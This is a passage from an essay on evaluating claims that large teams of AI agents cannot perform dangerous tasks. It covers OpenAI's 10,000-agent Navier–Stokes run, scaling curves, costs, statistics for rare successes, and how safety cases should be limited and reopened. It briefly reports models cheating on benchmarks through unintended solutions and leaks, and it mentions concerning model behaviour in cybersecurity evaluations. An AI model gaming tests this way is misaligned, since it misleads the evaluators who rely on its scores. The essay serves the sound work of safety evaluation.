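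If that group accounted for all the messages and tokens, each agent sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and produced about 48,000 tokens of output for every message sent. The agents would then have done a lot of work between messages. These averages don't show whether a few agents coordinated the rest.

OpenAI's smaller run solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. It is tempting to plot the two results as points at 100 and 10,000 agents, but much more than the team size differed:

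| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nearly 100 | about 10,000 in the successful group |
| Time | about 50 hours | 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Starting material | the problem | the problem and, later, the Euler solution |
| Model | an internal model | the internal model, then a further trained version |
| Ideas from other groups | none described | combined with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and passed on in new prompts |

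OpenAI's researchers also helped move ideas between groups. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the process to a bumblebee cross-pollinating different groups. The successful group thus benefited from agents outside it, so the count of 10,000 leaves out some agents that contributed.

The time is also uncertain. The 88 hours began when OpenAI launched its first agents, but the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes only after it had the Euler solution. If the Euler group started with the others, the enlarged effort had about 38 hours. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours would take 880,000 agent-hours, but that is an upper limit for the group because many of its agents probably joined late.

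The Navier–Stokes success was also selected from several attempts. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem (famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) and a few others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. A curve made only from problems that large teams solved would exaggerate the benefit of team size. Measuring that benefit would have required giving smaller teams the same problem, model and starting material, which OpenAI did not do.

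### More ability or only more speed

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who suggested that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, gave most of the credit for the proof to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI.

A percentage of credit is hard to interpret when a result may depend on both a better model and a large team. The proof would have needed both if one copy of the new model would have failed and 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed too. An inability claim also concerns one particular model, so the developer needs to know how much more that model can do in a larger group. Even if a better model helps far more than a larger team, the larger team could still make a harmful task possible.

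The proof itself provides some support for Brown's view. Scientific American reports that it followed a method similar to one the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. If so, a much smaller group had found a similar approach independently, though finding an approach is easier than completing the proof.

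Several experiments suggest that larger teams mainly save time. The smaller Opus 5.5 teams eventually caught up with the team of 100. On ProgramBench, single agents and teams of three also ended with similar average scores. In *Avalon-M1*, a single agent with a matched token budget achieved most of the organisation's gain but took about three times as long.

But averages can hide tasks that only teams complete. If teams of three fully rebuilt two of the 166 programs on which single agents scored nothing, the average would rise by only 0.012. In experiments by Park and colleagues, only teams finished the video game LP85, even when a single agent was given as many actions as a whole team. This is strong evidence about one game and one model, but weak evidence about mathematics with thousands of agents.

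An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving small groups enough time to catch up. The evaluator would freeze one model, choose problems that teams of 10 solve about half the time in 24 hours, and compare three set-ups:

- ten agents working as a team for 24 hours
- ten agents working separately for 24 hours, with the best result counting
- one agent working for 240 hours, with the same total token budget

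If the team adds only speed, the single agent should eventually solve about as many problems as the team, but if the team adds ability, the single agent's success rate should level off below the team's. With 20 trials of each, 10 successes for the team and 2 for the single agent would be convincing, since a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If the ten separate agents matched the team, the gain would come from having several attempts rather than from coordination.

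Over 240 hours, the single agent will fill its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) many times, so the test might measure poor memory instead of the lack of teammates. To prevent this, the evaluator can let the agent keep files and hand its work over to a fresh copy that reads its notes, with only one copy working at any time. The evaluator should also check whether the agent was still improving when it stopped. If it was, the experiment has not shown that it lacked the ability.

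The same test at full size is impractical because a single agent would need about 100 years to supply 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI could instead rerun the Navier–Stokes problem with groups of 100 and 1,000 agents, giving every group the same prompts and no ideas from other groups. It would have to use a version of the model from before the proof's release and block access to later web pages, since a model with access to the proof would not have to find it. If most groups of 1,000 succeeded, that would support Brown. If all the groups of 1,000 failed after running for several times 88 hours while groups of 10,000 succeeded, that would be evidence that the larger population adds ability.

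The difference between being too slow and lacking a skill matters less to an inability claim with a short deadline, because the team fails either way. Speed may also turn into ability over time, since agents that run AI experiments faster can help produce a better model with abilities they lacked. Brown thought a threefold speedup of AI research was possible but did not expect a hundredfold one soon. Anthropic reported that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. An inability claim that lasts for years would have to allow for speed turning into ability.

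### What large runs cost

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more expensive, with a public price of $50 per million output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at that price. He added that the cost of running the internal model is unknown.

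The table applies both rates of token use to different team sizes. The rate of 2 million tokens per agent comes from Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rate of 13 million comes from the Navier–Stokes run.

| Run | Output tokens | Cost at $20 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 agents, 2 million tokens each | 600 million | $12,000 | $30,000 |
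| 1,000 agents, 2 million each | 2 billion | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 agents, 2 million each | 20 billion | $400,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 agents, 13 million each | 130 billion | $2.6 million | $6.5 million |

The last row is consistent with what OpenAI executives told reporters, which was that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026).

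Besides output, an evaluator pays for rereading stored context, which costs $0.20 per million tokens with Opus 5.5. Rereading made up most of the extra cost of the teams that Vals AI tested. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens and then writes 1,000, the rereading and the writing each cost 2 cents, so rereading doubles the cost. The evaluator also pays for the agents' machines and for storing new context.

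One run at each team size from 3 to 300 uses 443 agents in total. At 2 million output tokens per agent and the Opus 5.5 price, that costs about $18,000, two-thirds of it for the team of 300. Sixteen runs at every size would cost about $280,000, or perhaps twice that with rereading. A large developer could afford that, but sixteen runs as large as the Navier–Stokes effort would cost more than $100 million at the GPT-6 Astra price.

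OpenAI could make ten runs with 1,000 agents for the price of one such run with 10,000, at the same budget per agent. Ten runs would give a success rate, which a single run can't. The smaller runs would usually be a better use of the money unless the claim depends on something that might appear only above 1,000 agents.

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Brown points out that current safety policies don't specify a budget for evaluations, even though a model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10. For a claim that a model can't do something, a natural starting point is the most that a plausible attacker could spend. If the developer can't afford to test at that level, it should state that budget in the written prediction and extrapolate from cheaper runs.

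### Cheaper checks

A shorter run with the full number of agents tests whether the harness can support them and whether they can divide the work without repeating it. Running 300 agents for 2 hours instead of 24 costs about a twelfth as much. The shorter run doesn't test the final score, because the teams' ranking can change later, as it did with Opus 5.5. It can also miss problems that build up as agents read one another's work. Shrinking the project along with the time limit doesn't fully solve this, because a small project has fewer parts that depend on one another.

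A smaller model costs less per token, so the evaluator can use it to rehearse the whole method. The evaluator can fit a curve to teams of up to 30, predict the results for 300 and 1,000, and check whether the rules for choosing a formula work. If they fail for the small model, there is little reason to trust them for the expensive one. However, the small model's exponent should not go into the claim. Avalon-M1-Mini and Nemotron 3 Super started from the same base model, yet working in a team usually helped one and hurt the other.

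Task difficulty should match as well. In Anthropic's web research tests, a team of five Opus 4.8 agents was no faster than one agent on problems that earlier models had always solved, but was typically about three times as fast on problems those models had solved less than half the time. Tasks that are hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so giving both models the same tasks could produce different curves for that reason alone. The evaluator can instead choose tasks for each model so that single agents succeed at about the same rate.

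An evaluator can use simulated teammates to test whether an agent copes with the communication in a very large group. For a group of 1,000, the evaluator runs 10 real agents and replaces the other 990 with a program that sends the real agents messages recorded in earlier runs. This needs about 1% of the model output of a full run. The harness in *Avalon-M1* would suit this test because messages reach an agent between its turns and never interrupt its work. Agents there can also choose to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all, so the evaluator could see whether they manage a heavier load sensibly.

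An agent's message load depends greatly on who receives each message. If each agent sends three messages an hour, as in the Navier–Stokes run, an agent that hears from only one colleague would receive three an hour. If every message went to everyone in a group of 100, each agent would receive about 300. Testing both rates with 10 live agents would show whether agents still have time to work at the higher rate.

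Recorded teammates can't answer questions, follow new instructions or use a discovery made by a live agent. The test therefore keeps the burden of reading messages but removes most of the benefit of having colleagues. Flint and colleagues successfully replaced live agents with their recorded choice probabilities, but those agents chose between only two words. On a real project, an evaluator should first replace half of a team of 30 with simulated agents and compare its score with that of 30 live agents. If the scores differ much, the evaluator can still use the simulation to detect an overloaded manager, but should leave its scores off the curve.

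## From the fitted curve to the inability claim

A forecast supports an inability claim only if it stays below the level at which harm becomes possible, so the direction of an error matters more than its size. A forecast that is too low can make a dangerous population look harmless, while one that is too high can prevent the developer from making a true claim.

| Error | Forecast for a large population | Reason |
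|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks close to their maximum score | Too low | Larger teams have no room to improve |
| A harness built for a few agents | Too low | Large teams lose work that a better harness would save |
| Leaving the coordinator out of N | Too low | Its output raises the scores of small teams most, which flattens the curve |
| A model without training in teamwork | Too low | Later training could help large teams more than small ones |
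| Reading zero successes as zero ability | Too low | Rare successes need more attempts than the test made |
| A power law without a ceiling | Too high | The formula keeps multiplying output after real teams would level off |
| One lucky run by the largest team | Too high | The curve becomes too steep |
| Ignoring duplicated work | Too high | The forecast counts repeated findings as new ones |

The effect of a lucky score on the forecast depends on the team size at which it occurs. Suppose an evaluator fits a power law to the scores of teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents. If chance raises the score at 8 agents by 20%, the forecast for 10,000 agents doubles. If chance raises the score at 1 agent by 20%, the forecast falls by 45%. The second error is more dangerous because it could lead the evaluator to claim an inability that doesn't exist.

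Cheating can also make the forecast too high if cheats count as successes, or too low if they count as failures, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. When Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, better detection found 11 more unintended solutions in the multi-agent results and 3 more in the best single-agent results. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 multi-agent problems, and the agents still solved 8 of them, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated what the team could do.

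A forecast that is too low is hard to correct because it gives the developer no reason to look further. The developer releases the model with weaker safeguards and may learn of the mistake only when someone runs the large population. If the forecast is too high, the developer may add monitoring it doesn't need, delay a useful product or pay for a larger test, though that test could also expose the error.

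The acceptable level of doubt in an inability claim depends on how much damage a mistaken release would do compared with needless safeguards. If the release would do 100 times as much, and safeguards would prevent that damage, they are worth having whenever the chance that the population is capable exceeds 1%. A developer also cannot assume that the effects of a weak harness and a missing ceiling cancel out unless it has measured both.

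### A worked case

All the data in this case are invented. A developer wants to claim that 10,000 copies of its model, working for 72 hours, could not find enough security flaws in widely used software to cause serious harm. The proxy is a body of software containing 1,000 planted flaws. Security experts judge that harm becomes possible once a team can find 120 of these flaws.

Each agent gets 72 hours and 2 million output tokens. The evaluator runs 12 teams at each size from 1 to 8, and results vary by about 20% between runs. Two curves fit the averages:

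- a power curve, 10.27 × N^0.346, in which each doubling of the team raises the total by 27%
- a logarithmic curve, 9.91 + 3.56 × log₂ N, in which each doubling adds 3.56 flaws

| Agents | Average flaws found (invented) | Power curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| 64 | not tested | 43 | 31 |
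| 1,000 | not tested | 112 | 45 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 249 | 57 |

Both curves fit every average to within about 0.3 flaws. The average at 8 agents has a standard error of 1.2 flaws from chance alone, so the pilot data aren't enough to choose between the curves. For 10,000 agents, one curve's forecast is above the threshold of 120 and the other's is below it.

Confidence intervals do not reveal the problem if the developer fits only one curve. For 10,000 agents, the logarithmic curve has a 90% interval of 49 to 66 flaws, which looks like a comfortable margin. The power curve's interval is about 150 to 410. Each interval accounts for chance variation in the pilot but not for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

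The evidence can still support a narrower claim. For 50 agents, the power curve predicts 40 flaws, with an upper limit of 48. The developer adds half as much again for better harnesses and training in teamwork, which brings the figure to 72. It then checks the claim against the top of Ord's range for λ, 0.7. Growth at that rate from the measured 20.8 flaws would give 75 at 50 agents, or 113 with the allowance. At 100 agents it would give 122 even without the allowance. The developer therefore sets the limit at 50 and writes:

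> Teams of up to 50 copies of this model, each with 2 million output tokens and 72 hours, are unlikely to find 120 of the 1,000 planted flaws. We tested teams of up to 8 in one harness, and our forecast includes a 50% allowance for better harnesses and for training in teamwork. We make no inability claim for larger teams because two curves that fit our results equally well predict 57 and 249 flaws for 10,000 agents.

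The sentence "We found no evidence that larger teams could cause harm" would also be true but misleading, because the developer tested no larger teams. The 50% allowance is a judgement, so stating it lets a reviewer challenge it.

The evaluator plans eight runs with 64 agents. Before starting them, the evaluator records 90% prediction intervals of 26 to 36 flaws for the logarithmic curve and 34 to 55 for the power curve. The intervals overlap from 34 to 36, so a result in that range would be consistent with both curves.

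If the runs average 41 flaws, the logarithmic curve has failed, and the power curve, refitted with the new result, predicts about 220 flaws for 10,000 agents. The developer then has to abandon the claim about that population and rely on safeguards instead. But it has now tested 64 agents, and the same checks as before would let it raise the limit from 50 agents to about 150.

An average of 31 would support the inability claim better but would not establish it. The power curve would no longer fit, and the logarithmic curve would still predict 57 flaws for 10,000 agents. However, a third formula, a fixed baseline plus a multiple of N^0.1, would fit all five averages to within one flaw and predict 72. The 50% allowance raises that to 108, only 10% below the threshold, and the prediction is for a population 156 times the size of the largest team tested. The developer would also have to explain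 why its agents gain so much less from larger teams than Ord's range implies. Testing about 500 agents would be a better next step than making a claim about 10,000.

### When every trial fails

In the planted-flaws case every team found something. Many dangerous tasks have no partial score, and the evaluator sees only failures. The rare-success formula then shows how many failures are enough. Suppose the developer wants the chance of any success in 10,000 independent attempts to be below 5%:

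1. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. It is below 5% only if p is below 1 − 0.95^(1/10,000), which is about 1 in 195,000.
2. If p were as high as that, n trials would all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule it out with 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%.
3. The number of trials needed is therefore n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 584,000.

Because the same p appears in both conditions, the answer is always ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4, times the number of attempts the claim covers. A claim about 100 attempts needs 5,840 failed trials. A smaller number leaves a good deal of doubt:

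| Failed trials, with no success | Highest p still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of success in 10,000 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 134 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 26% |
| 584,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 5% |

If a developer runs as many trials as the population would make and all of them fail, the developer still can't rule out a 95% chance that the population will succeed at least once. Running the required 584,000 trials would cost about $23 million, at 2 million output tokens per trial and the Opus 5.5 price. If one of those trials succeeded, the developer would need about 925,000.

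If the 10,000 agents instead work as 1,000 teams of ten, the developer needs 58,400 failed team trials, which again comes to 584,000 agent-runs.

The choice of targets matters too. Suppose 0.1% of attempts succeed against one target in 1,000, and the rest are impossible. If the evaluator spreads 584,000 trials evenly over the targets, there is a 56% chance that none succeeds. An attacker who knows which target is weak and directs all 10,000 attempts at it is nearly certain to succeed. The evaluator should therefore concentrate trials on the targets that experts think are weakest.

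Dividing the task into stages can reduce the number of trials needed to a practical level. If an attack has three stages that every attempt must pass, the overall chance of success stays below 1 in 195,000 when the chance of passing each stage is below 1.7%. About 236 trials per stage, or some 710 in total, would show this for all three stages with 95% joint confidence if every trial failed. The evaluator has to start the second and third stages from prepared positions because no agent has reached those stages.

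This saving depends on agents having no way to skip a stage, and on the prepared positions being at least as favourable as any that an agent in the population would reach. One of 10,000 agents may complete the first stage unusually well, which could make the second stage easy.

### One agent with the whole team's time

Another shortcut avoids running teams. The evaluator gives one agent the whole team's working time and tokens and treats its score as an upper bound on what the team could do. The argument is that if one agent fails with 576 hours, eight agents with 72 hours each must fail too.

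The reasoning comes from ordinary computing, where one processor can do the work of eight by taking turns. It runs the first program for a moment, saves its state, runs the next, and passes any messages between them. The result is the same, and only the time differs. For AI agents the argument holds under these conditions:

- The single agent can keep eight separate lines of work without mixing them up or losing any.
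- Nothing in the outside world changes while it takes turns, and no part of the task needs two actions at once.
- It divides its time at least as well as the team would.

Limited context breaks the first condition. Suppose a context window holds 1 million tokens. An agent that writes 16 million tokens fills it 16 times, and each time it has to summarise or discard part of what it knew. Eight agents writing 2 million tokens each fill their windows only twice. The single agent also tends to keep its early assumptions, while eight agents can start from different ones.

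A harness could fix this by storing eight separate contexts and running each in turn. The score would then be a valid bound if the outside world paused during the extra time, but the harness would just be running the same team more slowly. It would use as many tokens as the team and reduce only the number of machines needed at one time. Running 10,000 agents in turn for 72 hours each would take 82 years.

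Measured results confirm that the simpler version fails. Single agents given as many actions or hours as a whole team did worse than the team on the game LP85, in the experiments by Park and colleagues, and on the machine-learning task in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*.

Other published gaps are weaker evidence against the bound. On another game, FT09, Park and colleagues found that single agents succeeded 9.4% of the time, the best of three separate agents 25.9%, and teams of three 90%. On a puzzle about packing shapes into the smallest rectangle, four communicating copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.910, compared with 0.891 for the strongest solo run. In both comparisons, each solo agent had one agent's budget, so the results don't show how a single agent would do with the whole team's budget. The same caution applies to BrowseComp, where Opus 4.6 scored 83.73%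 as a single agent and 86.57% as a team. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team, according to R&D World.

Adding a fixed margin to the single agent's score would not make the bound reliable, because the gains from teamwork vary so much between games. A team of five got further on average than the best of five separate agents in 18 of the 25 games that Park and colleagues used, and less far in the other 7. The largest gain was 4.3 levels and the largest loss was 0.85. A margin based on the average game would have been far too small for LP85.

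The long single-agent run is still useful as a one-sided test. If the agent succeeds, the inability claim is false for any population with enough time and tokens to run one agent that long. If it fails, the developer learns much less about eight agents than about one.

### Limiting a claim

The claim in the worked case names a team size, a token budget, a time limit and a harness. Each closes a gap that the others leave open:

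- **Team size.** A limit on total tokens alone would allow 10,000 agents to work briefly, which may be enough for a task that divides well.
- **Total compute.** A limit of 50 agents alone would let an operator run 200 such teams one after another, each starting from the last team's notes. The claim should therefore set a total for the whole project, here 100 million output tokens.
- **Duration.** The claim needs a time limit for each run and an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues call the period that a safety case covers the deployment window, and compare extending it to renewing a certificate in other industries.
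- **Harness.** The developer should identify the version it tested and say how much improvement its allowance covers. Users can write their own harnesses, so this limit describes the evidence and can't be enforced.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the other limits, though a cap on concurrent copies is easy to misjudge because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. If agents generate text only 5% of the time, 100 simultaneous connections can serve 2,000 agents taking turns. One operator can also spread a team over many accounts. Total tokens are harder to hide, because every agent has to use them, but the developer still has to work out which accounts belong together.

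These controls disappear once the weights are public or stolen. Anyone with a copy can run as many agents as their hardware supports, and the developer can neither count nor stop them. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline after release, because others can copy and redistribute it. A developer writing a safety case for such a system therefore has to look further ahead. Clymer and colleagues treat the security of the weights as a deployment assumption that the developer must justify separately.

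For a model with public weights, the claim should cover the largest population a plausible attacker could afford. If each agent produces 2 million output tokens at $20 per million, $1 million pays for 25,000 agents. An attacker who owns the hardware might pay less. In the worked case, the power curve reaches the danger threshold at about 1,200 agents, whose output would cost only $48,000. The claim about 50 agents would therefore offer almost no reassurance if the weights were released or stolen.

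### When to reopen a claim

A developer should list in advance the events that would reopen a claim, because it will be tempted to explain them away once they happen. Goemans and colleagues recommend that a safety case include a written procedure for revising it. They also list defeaters, specific ways the evidence might fail to support the claim. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking and to revoke a certificate when new evidence invalidates it.

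For a claim that depends on team size, the list should include at least these events:

- A team within the limit beats the forecast. In the worked case, this would be an average above 48 flaws for teams of 50 in the tested harness.
- A new harness, or training in teamwork, uses up the allowance.
- Anyone succeeds at a proxy task that had produced only failures.
- The developer updates the model or gives it new tools.
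- The developer releases the weights or has reason to suspect a theft.
- Usage records show one operator running more agents than the claim covers.
- Prices fall far enough for a plausible attacker to afford a larger population.
- The proxy becomes too easy to measure further progress.

Evaluators already face the last of these problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

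Incidents can give evaluators reason to reassess a claim even when the test scores have not changed. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluators should likewise reassess a claim about team size if, for example, agents organise themselves into larger groups than those tested.

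### What developers publish

Anthropic's AI research determination for Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of how a developer words such a conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model remained far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and added that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. The system card's executive summary does not give the number of agents this conclusion covers.

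The measure of pace reflects however many agents Anthropic's staff were actually running, so in that respect it covers large groups without extrapolation from a pilot. But it applies to the company's own use and provides little evidence about a population ten times larger.

The same summary treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Anthropic's reason is that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for Mythos 5.1. Whether such an argument extends to thousands of copies depends on how consistent the weaknesses are. Adding copies won't help if every copy makes the same mistake every time, but if each makes it 95% of the time, a population that can recognise a good answer will soon have one.

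METR (2026) summarized its evaluation of Opus 5.5 for the model's system card. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Neither question specifies a number of agents. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic could describe outside testing as consistent with its determination, but not as confirming it.

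Outside testers also work at a much smaller scale than the companies. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that the companies' use of their own models takes roughly 10,000 times the compute available to outsiders. The figure is rough, but even a 100-fold gap would make a short outside test a small pilot.

Six weeks after the determination, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence that should reopen it. During an 11-week investigation, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold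 of "dramatic acceleration".

A doubling lies inside METR's interval, so the scores alone can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. The answer also depends on how much of the increase is due to AI. On the simplest accounting, if AI caused 60% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment also included unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The assessment therefore doesn't prove that the September conclusion about Opus 5.5 was wrong at the time, but a developer could not simply apply that conclusion to its newer models.

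The assessment also shows that individual and collective measures can differ widely. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's overall progress roughly doubled. Some of the difference may be because staff exaggerated in informal surveys. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

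METR had already criticised an earlier claim, made by Anthropic in February 2026, that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, although METR had also seen non-public material. The claim had a clear upper limit on the model's capability, and a similar limit on the number of copies would have helped readers judge how widely it applied.

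OpenAI faces a comparable question about compute. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computation for each answer, and OpenAI tests it separately only where it expects the difference to matter. This saves money but relies on the developer's judgement about which results will change with scale. If the same policy were applied to teams, most claims would rest on tests of single agents.

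METR stated its conditions more explicitly in its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with no risk-critical changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives". It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. Affordances, meaning what the model has the means to do, could include running thousands of copies, but METR did not mention team size in those conditions. Google DeepMind also did not specify exactly what system its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered.

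Developers could fill this gap with records they already keep. Anthropic gave METR figures for its spending over time on running AI agents. A determination could state how many agents were running when the company measured its pace of development, how many tokens they used, and how large an increase in either would require a new assessment.
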